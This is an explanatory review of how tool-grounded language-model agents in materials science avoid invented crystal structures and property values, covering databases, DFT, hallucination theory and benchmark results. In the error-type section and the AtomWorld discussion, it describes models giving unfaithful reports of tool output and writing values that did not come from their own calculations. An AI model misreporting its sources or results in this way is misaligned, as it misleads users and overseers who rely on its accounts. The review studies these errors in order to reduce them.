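# Grounding language-model agents in scientific tools to prevent invented structures and property values

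## What a claim about a material contains and which tools can supply it

Large language models answer questions about crystals as fluently as any others, but often no measurement or calculation supports the composition, structure or property value they give. Tool grounding is one proposed remedy. It relies on an agent, which is a language model in a loop that lets it call outside programs, read their output and decide what to do next. The agent has to fetch a value from a database or compute it with simulation code, instead of stating it from its trained weights alone (its parametric knowledge). How much protection this gives depends partly on the materials science, because a claim about a crystal has several parts and no single tool supplies them all.

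### The parts of a claim

Titanium dioxide, TiO₂, is the white pigment in most paint. The formula gives only the composition, two oxygen atoms for each titanium atom. Those atoms can pack into several crystal structures, called polymorphs, including rutile, anatase and brookite. These polymorphs differ in density, stability and optical behaviour, so a statement about "TiO₂" does not identify a specific material.

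For anatase, a full claim also includes the space group, I4₁/amd (number 141 of 230), which labels the symmetry of the repeating pattern. The claim also includes the lattice parameters, which are the edge lengths and angles of the unit cell, the box that repeats to fill the crystal. Materials Cloud, an open platform for computational materials data, lists edges of 3.804, 3.804 and 9.614 ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre), all at right angles. The atomic positions are fractions of those edges. With a titanium atom at the origin, an oxygen atom sits straight above it at about 0.208 of the long edge, or 2.00 Å away. That fits the Materials Project description of anatase, in which each titanium atom has four oxygen neighbours at 1.95 Å and two at 2.01 Å. Crystallographers keep all of this in a CIF (Crystallographic Information File), a plain text file that simulation codes can read. A language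 model can write a CIF with invented values, but the values in a real one are consistent with each other. If the long edge were changed to 12 Å and the fractions stayed the same, the longer bond would grow to an implausible 2.5 Å.

The energies say whether the crystal should exist at all. Formation energy compares a compound with its elements. Following the Materials Project's *Phase Diagrams (PDs)*, for TiO₂ it is

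ΔE = E(TiO₂) − μ(Ti) − 2μ(O),

where E is the energy of the compound and each μ is the energy of one atom of the pure element. Dividing by three gives the value per atom. A negative result means only that the compound beats its elements. It must also beat every other compound or mixture that the same atoms could form, and energy above hull measures this. Plot the formation energy of every known phase against composition, and draw the tightest convex boundary beneath the points. Phases on that boundary, the hull, are stable in the calculation. The height of any other phase above it is the energy per atom that the phase would release by turning into the most stable mix.

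The Materials Project entry for a little-known monoclinic form of TiO₂ gives a formation energy of −3.504 electronvolts (eV) per atom and an energy above hull of 0.008 eV. It also lists anatase at 0.006 eV above hull, so the formation energy of anatase, which has the same composition, must be about −3.506 eV. This difference is too small to rank the two forms, because the Materials Project's *Glossary of Terms* gives the precision of these calculations as several thousandths of an electronvolt. According to the glossary, an energy above hull of more than 0.2 eV per atom suggests a compound that chemists may never manage to make, though this varies widely between chemistries.

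The last property is the band gap, the energy an electron needs to jump from the filled states of a crystal to the empty ones. It governs which light the crystal absorbs and whether it conducts electricity. A University of Oulu database of vibrational spectra lists the Materials Project value for anatase, 2.062 eV, but experiments give about 3.2 eV.

### Measured and computed values

Materials Cloud gives a measured unit cell and a computed band gap of 2.14 eV on the same page for anatase. The cell comes from a 1972 study of a natural crystal from the Binn valley in Switzerland. The crystal was at 800 °C, so the cell is slightly larger than it would be at room temperature.

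Most such calculations use density functional theory (DFT), the standard quantum-mechanical method for computing the energies and properties of materials. DFT replaces the problem of many interacting electrons with a simpler one about their density. One term in the theory has no known exact form, so physicists use an approximation called a functional. PBE is the most common functional for crystals. The choice of functional can change a computed band gap a great deal. In *Model for bandgap_JVASP_5_TiO2*, a benchmark from the US standards institute NIST, the PBE gap for one TiO₂ entry differs from the measured gap by 1.52 eV, while the gap from another functional, GLLB-SC, differs by 0.53 eV. A claim about a computed gap is therefore incomplete unless it names the functional.

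DFT calculations predict structures more accurately than band gaps. For silicon, calculations with the DFT code OpenMX give lattice constants between 5.35 and 5.41 Å, close to the measured 5.43 Å, but a band gap of about 0.54 eV, less than half the measured 1.17 eV. If an agent returns both values from the same calculation, the reader can't tell from the format which one is reliable.

According to Berkeley Lab (2026), less than one percent of compounds have experimental data in the open literature, so claims about most materials have to be grounded in calculations. Even these calculations rely partly on experiment. The Materials Project adjusts its energies with corrections fitted to measured data. For the monoclinic TiO₂, the correction is −0.687 eV per oxygen atom, or about −0.46 eV per atom averaged over all atoms. It cancels when comparing the energies of two forms of TiO₂, but it changes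 the formation energy of each.

Stored values also change between database releases. According to the Materials Project's *Database Versions*, the release of October 19, 2026 corrected inconsistencies in one of the project's sets of stability data. The project has also begun recomputing its core materials with a newer functional, r²SCAN, and had finished about 26% of them by the June release. Two agents that query the same entry a year apart can therefore report different energies without either inventing a value.

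### What each kind of tool returns

Databases are the simplest tools. The Materials Project, a free database run by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, holds more than 200,000 computed materials and returns structures, energies and band gaps for a formula, a set of elements or an entry number. JARVIS-DFT, from NIST, provides similar data computed with other functionals, but its better band gaps cover fewer materials. All 37,646 systems have a band gap from its standard functional, 15,655 have one from TBmBJ, which generally does better on gaps, and 40 have one from HSE06, which needs more computing time. The Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD) gathers crystal structures from the literature, mostly from diffraction experiments, and supplies unit cells and atomic positions but not energies. Some computed records include ICSD numbers. For example, an iron silicide entry in a database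 at the Technical University of Denmark has both a Materials Project number and an ICSD number, so an agent could follow it from the calculation back to the experiment.

Databases can also return an explicit null result when they have no record. For a compound that nobody has catalogued, an agent needs tools that build and calculate. *Crystalyse* (2025), an agent for materials design, combines several. SMACT checks whether the formula is chemically sensible, for example whether the charges balance (one Ti⁴⁺ and two O²⁻ do). Chemeleon, a generative model, proposes arrangements of the atoms. A machine-learned force field, MACE-MP-0, then shifts the atoms towards lower energy and estimates the formation energy. A server built on the pymatgen library compares the result with hulls drawn from 271,617 calculated structures. Every step produces a definite-looking output. Unlike a database, Chemeleon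 will propose a structure for a compound that cannot exist, and the later steps have to detect the error.

Force fields of this type are fast models trained on DFT results. MatterSim, another widely used one, was trained on 17 million DFT-labelled structures, according to *A Survey of AI for Materials Science* (Van, Verma and colleagues, 2025). *MatPES-R2SCAN-2025.2* (Kaplan, Liu and colleagues) offers a smaller training set of 386,544 structures computed with r²SCAN. A force field approximates DFT, which approximates nature, so its output can carry errors from both approximations. The setup in *Crystalyse* gives no uncertainty for individual calculations, and the agent reports only point estimates.

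Some tools edit a crystal the agent already has. *LATHE* (Zheng, Jia and Fung, 2026) describes one that adjusts a structure towards a requested bond length, angle, volume or space group, while MatterSim penalises implausible energies.

| Tool | Input | Output | Basis of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICSD | Formula or entry number | Published crystal structure | Mostly diffraction experiments |
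| Materials Project, JARVIS-DFT | Formula, elements or entry number | Structure, energies, band gap | Stored DFT calculations |
| SMACT | Formula | Pass or fail | Chemical rules |
| Chemeleon | Formula | Candidate structures | Patterns in known crystals |
| LATHE | Structure and geometric target | Edited structure | Numerical optimisation |
| MACE-MP-0, MatterSim | Structure | Energy, forces, relaxed structure | A model fitted to DFT |
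| Property predictor | Composition or structure | One property, such as a band gap | A model fitted to computed or measured data |
| DFT code | Structure and settings | Energy, relaxed structure, band gap | A new DFT calculation |

### The agent loop

A user asks for the band gap of anatase. The model's prompt lists the available tools, with a name, a description and the accepted inputs for each. The model reasons that a database should have the value and writes a tool call, a structured request such as a search for the formula TiO₂. The surrounding software runs the search and adds the reply to the text the model reads next. The reply lists several polymorphs, so the model selects the anatase entry, mp-390, and writes another call for its details. The returned record gives a band gap of 2.062 eV, and the model then writes the answer.

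In that last step, the model writes its answer by the same text generation it would use to produce a number without a tool. Having the record in its context makes the model likely to copy it, but the basic loop does not force the answer to match the record. Guaranteeing a match requires extra mechanisms, such as provenance checks, which trace each value to the tool call that produced it.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024, is a common standard for connecting models to tools, so developers no longer have to write a separate connection for every pair. An MCP server lists its functions, and any compatible agent can call them. The Materials Project's *MP + LLMs (MCP)* describes the project's own server. Its `search` function returns brief information on many materials, and its `fetch` function returns detailed information on one. The server works with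 software from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

Chemists built the best-known early agents of this kind in 2023. ChemCrow connected a language model to chemistry software, and Coscientist designed chemical experiments and ran them on laboratory hardware. Materials researchers followed with systems such as LLMatDesign, which proposes changes to a compound, evaluates them and tries again, and ChatMOF, for porous crystals called metal–organic frameworks. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science*, describe a shift from models that passively perform a single task to agents that pursue a goal over many steps. By 2026 the toolkits had grown large and MCP had become a common way to package them. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A collaborative agent with two lightweight synergistic models*, split the work between a model that calls the tools and another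 that interprets the results. Their system generated 30,000 candidate catalysts and narrowed them to 38 within 48 hours. *A survey of agentic materials science and engineering* (2026) places simple tool use at Level 2 on a scale from 0 to 5. It finds that systems in all five of its main task areas have reached Level 3, where agents plan several steps and humans check the key decisions.

### Four ways a stated value can be wrong

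Suppose the agent answers that anatase has a band gap of 2.7 eV, and its log contains no tool call. If no source or calculation produced the number, the agent fabricated it. If it had answered 3.2 eV, it might have been repeating its training text, and the answer would be true but not grounded in a tool. A reader who sees only the answer cannot tell whether the agent recalled the number or invented it.

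Suppose the agent does query the database, receives 2.062 eV and writes that the Materials Project gives 3.2 eV. This is an unfaithful report, an answer that changes, omits or adds to what the tool returned. Although 3.2 eV is closer to the experimental value, the statement about the source is false, and anyone who tries to reproduce it will fail.

An inherited error is already present in the tool's output, so an agent that copies the output accurately repeats the error and still passes any test of faithfulness. In early 2025, forum user SiLiKhon reported in *(Bug in the DB?) Band gap for mp-1211100 became 0* that the Materials Project had changed the band gap of a lithium–boron–hydrogen compound from 6.14 eV to 0 eV, the value for a metal. A staff member first replied that zero was probably right. SiLiKhon then counted 841 electron levels below the energy up to which levels were supposedly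 filled, one more than the compound's electrons could occupy. The staff member recomputed the gap from the stored data and got 5.84 eV by one method and 6.14 eV by another. The Materials Project's *Electronic Structure* now uses the compound to show users how to check a suspicious zero.

The remaining error is misattribution, in which a correct value is attached to the wrong material or quantity. The Materials Project's `fetch` function accepts a bare formula and returns only the most stable match, so an agent that sends "TiO₂" when the user asked about anatase can return the band gap of a different polymorph. An agent can also quote a direct gap (the smallest energy jump in which the electron keeps its momentum) as the band gap. For anatase, Materials Cloud lists a direct gap of 2.47 eV and a band gap of 2.14 eV.

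Band gaps that DFT underestimates can fall under either of the last two headings, depending on how the agent labels them. When asked about the real crystal, an agent that answers "2.06 eV, computed with PBE" passes on an inherited error but names the method that caused it. If it calls 2.06 eV the measured gap, it misattributes a correct calculation.

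## Theory of why language models invent structures and values

Fabrication has the most developed theory of these errors. Computer scientists usually study it under the broader term "hallucination", which covers any plausible falsehood that a model produces. Language models go through two main stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text. In post-training, developers adjust it to answer questions accurately and helpfully. According to the theory, hallucination originates in pretraining and persists because of how developers score models afterwards.

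### Facts that the training text never states

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) distinguishes systematic facts from arbitrary ones. A model can learn a rule for deciding whether 572 is less than 120,523, but no rule determines what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday, so the model can't work that out if it hasn't read the answer. The paper's argument concerns arbitrary facts, and it holds even if every sentence in the training text is true.

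The argument rests on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. Similarly, a language model is calibrated if the probabilities it gives to statements match, on average, how often those statements occur in real text. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration because correcting a mismatch improves their predictions. If a fifth of all band gap statements in real text concern compounds missing from the training sample, a calibrated model has to devote about a fifth of its own band gap statements to ones it has not read. Nearly all of these unread statements are false, because each compound has one true value and many false ones, and the training text gives no basis for telling them apart.

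Alan Turing found a way to estimate how much a sample leaves out. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 logged sightings are of species that appear only once in the log, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Kalai and Vempala used this estimate to prove that a calibrated model's rate of false statements cannot fall far below the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text.

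Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, extended the proof to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here err is the pretrained model's error rate on questions that occur as often as they do in real text, and N is the number of training examples. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by N. |E| is the smallest number of plausible wrong answers to any question. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing how often the model gives answers to which it assigns a probability above 1/|E| with how often those answers appear in real text.

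If a model is trained on ten million examples that each state the band gap of a compound, and two million of them cover a compound that appears in no other example, the singleton rate is 0.2. If band gaps run from 0.00 to 10.00 eV in steps of 0.01, each question has 1,000 wrong answers and the second term is 0.002. The third term is 0.042. A perfectly calibrated model (δ = 0) therefore gets at least 15.6% of such questions wrong. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 20.4%, so the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve is between these two figures. With the same singleton rate but fewer than about 300,000 examples, the third term is larger than the first and the bound gives no information.

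The unavoidable errors fall on compounds that the text never mentions. The two million compounds mentioned only once indicate how many are missing, but a model could memorise all two million and make no errors on them.

This step is a mathematical proof, but its assumptions only partly fit materials. The theorem treats each correct answer as a random draw, independent of the others. Band gaps are partly predictable from chemistry, so a model trained on text about related compounds can often estimate them fairly well. The theorem also treats an error of 0.01 eV the same as an error of 5 eV. The proof is therefore stronger evidence that a model's values for real compounds will be inexact than that they will be far off.

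Models also make errors on facts that follow from a rule. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier version of the same work, asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". It answered 2 or 3 every time. The model processes text in chunks of several letters, which makes counting letters awkward. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and got the right answer, 1. The paper's general theorem also covers such cases. It compares a model's error rate when writing answers with its error rate when used to sort valid answers from random errors, in a test with equal numbers of each. The first rate is at least about twice the second, so an internal representation that makes valid answers hard to recognise also leads the model to produce false ones.

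### Why models guess instead of abstaining

The bound does not apply to a model that gives up calibration and replies "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says hallucinations are not inevitable for this reason. Kalai and colleagues argue that models often guess anyway because of how developers score them.

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", and deducts t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a number between 0 and 1. A model whose chance of being right is p can expect

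p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering. Multiplying this by 1 − t leaves p − t, so answering beats abstaining only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points (the 2025 preprint misprints this as 2). A model with a 60% chance of giving the right band gap can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points and does better to abstain. With an 80% chance it can expect 0.2 points and does better to answer. Ordinary right-or-wrong scoring corresponds to t = 0. Wrong answers then cost nothing, and any guess with some chance of being right beats an honest "I don't know". Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined in 2025, nine score this way.

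For the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues measured how a simple safeguard affects models' results under such scoring. They put the 4,326 factual questions in the SimpleQA test to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. With the safeguard on, each model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44% of the questions to 14%, but its right answers also fell, from 49% to 42%. Accuracy dropped for all four models, so a leaderboard based on accuracy would rank the more error-prone versions higher. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in each question, the safeguard raised every model's score. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points per wrong answer, which is worse than if they had abstained on every question.

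The algebra is certain, and the experiment shows that caution lowers accuracy scores. It is plausible that models guess partly because developers select them by such scores, but how much of the guessing this explains is harder to establish and has not been tested.

### How recall depends on model size and topic

The bound describes an idealised model and does not predict how well a particular one will recall a particular subject. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured this with scholarly references. They asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from energy, with more than eight million works in the OpenAlex catalogue, to the prevention of school dropout in rural areas, with 32. An automated service checked the 8,913 references that came back, another model judged their relevance, and the two results gave a quality score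 between 0 and 1. For 16 models of conventional design, the best fit was

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19),

where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) in billions, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), that runs from 0 to 1.

On this curve, a model with 70 billion parameters scores about 0.57 on a topic with a million works and 0.25 on a topic with a thousand. A model with 405 billion parameters scores 0.51 on the smaller topic. In general, a tenfold increase in parameters makes up for a roughly 1,600-fold drop in the amount of literature. Model size and topic together account for 60% of the variation in quality.

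Even very large models do poorly on obscure topics. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on rural school dropout. According to the fitted curve, a model would need tens of trillions of parameters to score 0.90 on rural school dropout.

The kind of error changes with model size as well. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, gave nine references on political science, and eight cited the same 1971 book with different publication years. Larger models more often cited a real paper and got one detail wrong. The equivalent for a crystal would be a real compound with the right space group and a wrong lattice parameter, which is harder to spot.

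Smith and colleagues measured these results, but only for references, not for numerical facts. They used the size of the literature as a stand-in for the training text, which they could not inspect. One of them co-founded the service that checked the references, but the other four tested it against human reviewers, and it never passed a reference the reviewers had judged fake.

References may also be easier for models to get right than structures and property values. A Russian news report by Губайловский, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, describes a Stanford study in which the newest models almost never cited works that do not exist. This fits Kalai and Vempala's earlier point that most references appear many times, in catalogues, on web pages and in other papers, so models are not statistically forced to invent them. A lattice parameter that appears in a single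 table lacks this repetition.

A model may fail to retrieve even a fact it has learned when the question takes another form. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained two copies of a small model on the same invented capitals, always in the form "The capital of X is Y". One copy had previously been trained on other capitals in five formats, and the other had been trained on them only in sentences. Both completed the familiar sentence almost perfectly. When the prompt was a list entry, "- Capital of X:", the first copy gave the right capital for 97.7% of the facts and the second for none. In a similar test with numerical facts (populations), the figures were 99.1% and 3.8%. Papers report many material properties in tables, but users ask about them in sentences, so if large models have the same weakness, they will fail to retrieve some values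 they have learned.

### How post-training can reinforce false statements

Many developers now use reinforcement learning in post-training. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer many times, and training makes the attempts with correct answers more likely, including everything in their reasoning. Suppose a model reasons that anatase has a band gap of 3.6 eV and rutile one of 3.4 eV, and concludes that anatase has the larger gap. Because the conclusion is correct, training reinforces it along with both band gap values, even though the values are too high.

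Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, tested whether models retain false statements from their own reasoning. They trained six open models on two sets of 3,609 questions, one of trivia and one about stories and articles. They extracted false statements from the reasoning behind correct answers and turned each into a multiple-choice question with the false statement among the options. They then compared how often the model picked the false statement before and after the training step that rewarded it. The rate rose by 4.83 percentage points on average, compared with 0.17 points for false statements from questions outside the training set.

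Retracting a statement later in the reasoning made almost no difference to how strongly models memorised it. When "none of the above" was among the options, models chose it 7.23 points less often after the reward. The effect on any one statement is small, but between 27% and 55% of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained a false statement, and the models retained what they had memorised after a second round of training.

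Picking an option is easier than writing a statement from scratch, so the multiple-choice results do not show how often models would produce these falsehoods unprompted. But the models' probability of writing the rewarded statements also rose sharply, which suggests that the effect is not confined to multiple choice. It is not yet known whether the effect extends to numerical properties of materials.

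### Why materials data are a hard case

None of this work studied materials, so applying it to them is an inference, but a reasonable one, because materials data combine several of the conditions that produce errors.

Choosing any three of 80 elements, with up to four atoms of each in the formula, gives about 4.5 million distinct formulas, and choosing four gives nearly 380 million. Chemistry rules out most of these, and most of the rest have no published measurements. Most developers do not publish their training text, so outsiders cannot count the singletons, the facts that appear in it only once. It seems likely that a few famous materials, such as silicon and titanium dioxide, take up much of the discussion, while thousands of others appear once or twice. A compound that an agent has just designed does not appear at all, so a model without tools can only estimate its properties.

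Crystal structures add a different difficulty because their numbers have to agree with each other. The unit cell of anatase contains 12 atoms, so writing it out in full takes 42 numbers: 36 coordinates and six lengths and angles. Symmetry leaves only three free, which are two edge lengths and the height of one oxygen atom. A model that writes the file from memory has to keep the other 39 consistent with the symmetry. If it got each of the 42 numbers right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it would produce a fully correct cell only about 66% of the time. The singleton bound does not apply here, since the dependent numbers follow from a rule. The problem is closer to counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", because a short program applies the rule correctly every time and predicting text is an awkward way to apply it.

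Many properties also have more than one published value. For example, the measured and computed band gaps of anatase differ. The singleton theorem assumes one correct answer per question, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of an error leaves out questions that depend on unstated context. "What is the band gap of anatase?" is one such question. A model trained on several values could give any of them without naming the method, or produce a number in between that matches none of them.

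### What the theory predicts for tools

A language model with access to a database can look facts up instead of recalling them. Kalai and Vempala regard this as a justified remedy even if the database contains nothing beyond the training text, because a neural network stores such facts less reliably. Kalai and colleagues (2025) describe a system that never hallucinates because it answers only from a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. A materials agent with a database and a simulation code has close equivalents of these two tools, but it does not automatically say "I don't know" when they cannot provide an answer.

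Unfaithful reports may also be avoidable. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why a model must contradict a document it has been given, since software can compare the answer with the document and discard any mismatch. Provenance checks do this for tool output.

Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong scoring still rewards a guess when a search returns nothing conclusive. Suppose an agent faces 100 questions and the database has records for 90 of them. On the other ten, the agent has a 5% chance of guessing each value correctly. Guessing on those ten adds half a point on average under right-or-wrong scoring, but loses an average of 28 points under the penalty for t = 0.75. If developers select models by right-or-wrong scores, fabrication should therefore persist mainly where a tool is missing, fails or returns a null result. Researchers can test this prediction by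 switching tools off.

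## Tests of what models get wrong without tools

Without tools, a model must answer from what it learned in training and what the question contains. Researchers have tested models this way on formulas, crystal structures, property values and chemical reasoning. Most of these tests count every kind of wrong answer, so a high error rate alone is not evidence of fabrication.

### Formulas

The simplest test is to decide whether a formula could belong to a stable compound. *Crystalyse* includes one such test, TRINITY Gold, with 2,087 formulas. The ICSD lists 1,500 of them as known compounds, and the other 587 are hypothetical compounds that lie more than 0.5 eV per atom above the hull in the Materials Project. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash had to reason about the charges of the atoms and answer yes or no. SMACT, the rule-based formula checker, classified the same formulas.

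| Method | Accuracy, plain formulas | Accuracy, ICSD-style formulas | Unstable formulas accepted (plain) | Known compounds accepted (plain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.5% | 89.4% | 304 | 70.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.1% | 90.8% | 330 | 81.8% |
| SMACT | 90.8% | 90.8% | 0 | 87.1% |
| Always answering "stable" | 71.9% | 71.9% | 587 | 100% |

On plain formulas, both models did worse than a program that answers "stable" every time. GPT-4o accepted slightly more than half of the unstable formulas, and about 22% of the formulas it called stable were unstable. (*Crystalyse* gives 14.5–15.8% for the two models, but those figures are shares of all the formulas tested.)

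The models' accuracy rose by 20 to 25 points when the researchers rewrote the formulas in the style of the ICSD, for example "Ca Ti O₃" instead of "CaTiO₃". The researchers concluded that the models were relying on patterns memorised from their training text, where some ways of writing a formula are more common than others. Tokenisation, the splitting of text into chunks, probably doesn't explain the gain. A split in the middle of an element's symbol could hide the element, but such splits occur in 95.2% of the ICSD-style formulas and 92.8% of the plain ones, so the ICSD style should have been slightly harder.

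That conclusion is plausible, but the two styles can differ by more than spaces. One compound, for example, is written Be₄Co₂H₅₆C₆N₁₂O₂₉ in the plain format and (Co(NH₃)₆)₂(Be₄O(CO₃)₆)(H₂O)₁₀ in the ICSD style. The ICSD version shows the ammonia, carbonate and water groups, which a model could use to work out the charges without memorising anything. Hypothetical compounds have no ICSD entry to supply such groupings, so the notation itself may have revealed some of the answers.

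The choice of formulas also favours SMACT. It rejected all 587 unstable formulas, so the test contains no unstable formula that obeys its rules. Copper(II) iodide, CuI₂, would be an example, because its charges balance (one Cu²⁺ and two I⁻) but it breaks down into copper(I) iodide and iodine. The researchers also kept only charge-neutral formulas among the known compounds, which suits a program that looks for charge balance, though SMACT still rejected 12.9% of them. The unstable compounds' energies above the hull are more than twice the 0.2 eV beyond which synthesis becomes doubtful, whereas a designer's difficult cases lie much closer to the hull.

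GPT-4o dates from May 2024 and this version of Gemini from January 2025. There appear to be no published TRINITY Gold results for 2026 models. The test is good evidence that models from 2024 and early 2025 could not reliably apply a rule that a short program applies in milliseconds. It provides little evidence of how well a current model or SMACT would judge a realistic new candidate.

### Crystal structures

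*AtomWorld* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests more recent models by giving them a crystal file (CIF) and an instruction to edit it, such as inserting an atom between two others at a stated distance. The main test has 250 questions for each of ten kinds of edit, on Materials Project crystals of 10 to 100 atoms. A program accepts the new file if it has the right atoms and their positions match the correct structure to within 0.5 Å.

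Claude Opus 4.6 generally did best in a group of models that included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models usually succeeded at replacing, deleting or adding an atom. They did less well at moving one atom towards another, and their success rates were below 12% for rotating a group of atoms around a central one.

The models treated these edits as arithmetic and worked through them step by step. In a simplified version with two points and no CIF, Gemini 2.5 Pro shifted a point without error, but it placed rotated points an average of about 16 units from their correct positions. Models often tried to compute a rotation matrix, the standard method, but applied it inconsistently. In another case, Qwen3 32B calculated where to insert a praseodymium atom but instead wrote the midpoint between the two neighbours into the CIF, leaving a precise coordinate that did not come from its calculation.

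Smaller tests, run only on older models, measured whether models know the file format. Gemini 2.5 Pro repaired all 22 damaged files, while Llama 3 70B repaired 55%. When asked to write files for 20 simple crystals, OpenAI's o3 got all of them right and Llama got none. Models succeeded more often with the compound a structure type is named after than with a less famous compound of the same type. For example, they did better on sodium chloride (rock salt) than on magnesium selenide with the same structure. The prompt gave the length of the cell edge, and the atoms sit at the same fractional positions in both crystals, so a model that knew the rule for the structure should have written both files equally well. This fits the theory that models recall often-repeated examples more reliably than rare ones.

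Lv and colleagues also let DeepSeek's chat model write and run code with the pymatgen library. The model's success rate rose from 46% to 83% on insertions but only from 7% to 18% on rotations. The library can rotate atoms exactly, but the model still has to write the correct code to do it.

Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Multimodal Foundation Models for Crystallographic Reasoning*, tested the reverse skill of reading a structure from its atoms. They cut small balls of 57 to 390 atoms from ten crystals and asked nine models for properties such as density and the dimensions of the unit cell. In one part of the test, they gave the models examples from the other nine materials but none from the one being tested. They gave each predicted property a "hallucination score" of 0 if it was within 10% of the reference, 0.5 if it was 10% to 25% off, and 1 if it was further off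 or physically impossible. The average scores ranged from 0.18 for molybdenum disulfide to 0.53 for lead sulfide, with anatase at 0.43.

For lead sulfide, the models' cell edges were off by about 41% and their angles by 22° to 25°. Crystallographers can describe this crystal with a cube, which has edges of 5.94 Å and angles of 90°, or with a smaller "primitive" cell, which has edges of 4.20 Å and angles of 60°. The cube's edges are √2 times as long, or 41% longer, and its angles are 30° larger. The researchers compared the answers with the primitive cell, so most of the error probably comes from models that gave the cube, which is misattribution rather than an invented structure.

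*SCALAR* (Polat, Serpedin and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with newer models, supplied the crystal file and asked for the density, volume and atomic spacing of a nanoparticle cut from that crystal. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash gave impossible or self-contradictory values far less often than the 2024 model Claude 3 Haiku. When models had to pick which of three crystals matched a set of properties, Grok 4.1 Fast was right 81% of the time and Claude 3 Haiku 33%, no better than chance. A simple geometric calculation from the unit cell gave the atomic spacing with an average error of 1.9%.

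A model may answer a question about a structure correctly by copying something from the question. Software that describes crystals in words often prints the space group, so a model can repeat it without examining the atoms. In *CARAT*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote questions that copying alone could not solve. Each question came with four lists of neighbouring atoms and a link to the list that applied. Their model quoted the link, but when they redirected it to another list, the model gave the same answer in 95.6% of cases. After training on such questions, it answered 99.8% correctly. An agent that reads a database record could make the same mistake if the answer depends on combining two of the record's fields.

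### Models trained to write crystal files

Some developers train language models to generate crystal structures. As De Breuck, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Generative AI for Crystal Structures*, they take a model already trained on general text and train it further on crystallographic information files (CIFs) or similar files. The model then writes new files the way it writes other text. Crystal databases contain mostly low-energy arrangements of atoms, so files that resemble their entries tend to describe plausible crystals, even though the model never calculates an energy.

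Developers can also train models to prefer stable crystals. *From Knowledge to Action* (2026) describes a hackathon project in which the CrysGen team trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on known structures, then used energy above hull to teach it this preference. The team reports that a high fraction of the model's output was structurally valid and reasonably stable.

Specialised training does not necessarily make a model better at other work with crystals. Lv and colleagues tested two models specialised for science, NatureLM and LLaMat, on the first 16 questions for each kind of edit, and both scored zero. General chat models did far better. A crystal generator, unlike a chat model, is meant to propose new structures, so its output becomes a fabrication only if an agent presents it as a known or stable material.

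### Property values

When a model states a property value without a tool, it may be recalling a published number or estimating one from related compounds. *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by checking the third digit of values whose first two digits are right. The third digit is almost always right if the model recalled the value, but only about one time in ten if it estimated it.

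The test covered nine models from the GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 families. For atomic weights, which appear in many tables, when the models got the first two digits right, they also got the third right 97.7% of the time. For the solubility of molecules in a widely used dataset that had been public for years, the figure was 12.2%, about the same as for a dataset published after the models' training (11.3%). The models therefore do not seem to have memorised these solubilities. Their solubility estimates still had a correlation of 0.78 with the measured values, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

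When a model states a solubility to three digits, the first digit can be a sensible estimate while the other two are close to random. The extra digits make the value look measured or calculated when it was not.

Busch and colleagues then gave the models 1,000 solved examples and hid the context in stages, first removing the name of the property, then changing the scale of the values and finally replacing the chemical symbols with arbitrary characters. With all three changes, Gemini 2.5 Pro's correlation fell only from 0.96 to 0.92 for solubility, but from 0.72 to 0.35 for lipophilicity, a measure of how readily a molecule dissolves in fat rather than water. The model could learn solubility from the examples alone, while its lipophilicity estimates relied heavily on prior knowledge.

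Prior knowledge could also make predictions worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score for predicting the energy needed to break molecules into atoms rose from about 0.06 to 0.44 when the context was hidden. In 19 of 27 combinations of model and dataset, predictions were worse with 60 examples than with none, apparently because the examples conflicted with the model's assumptions but were too few to override them. Values that an agent retrieves from a database may also fail to override its assumptions.

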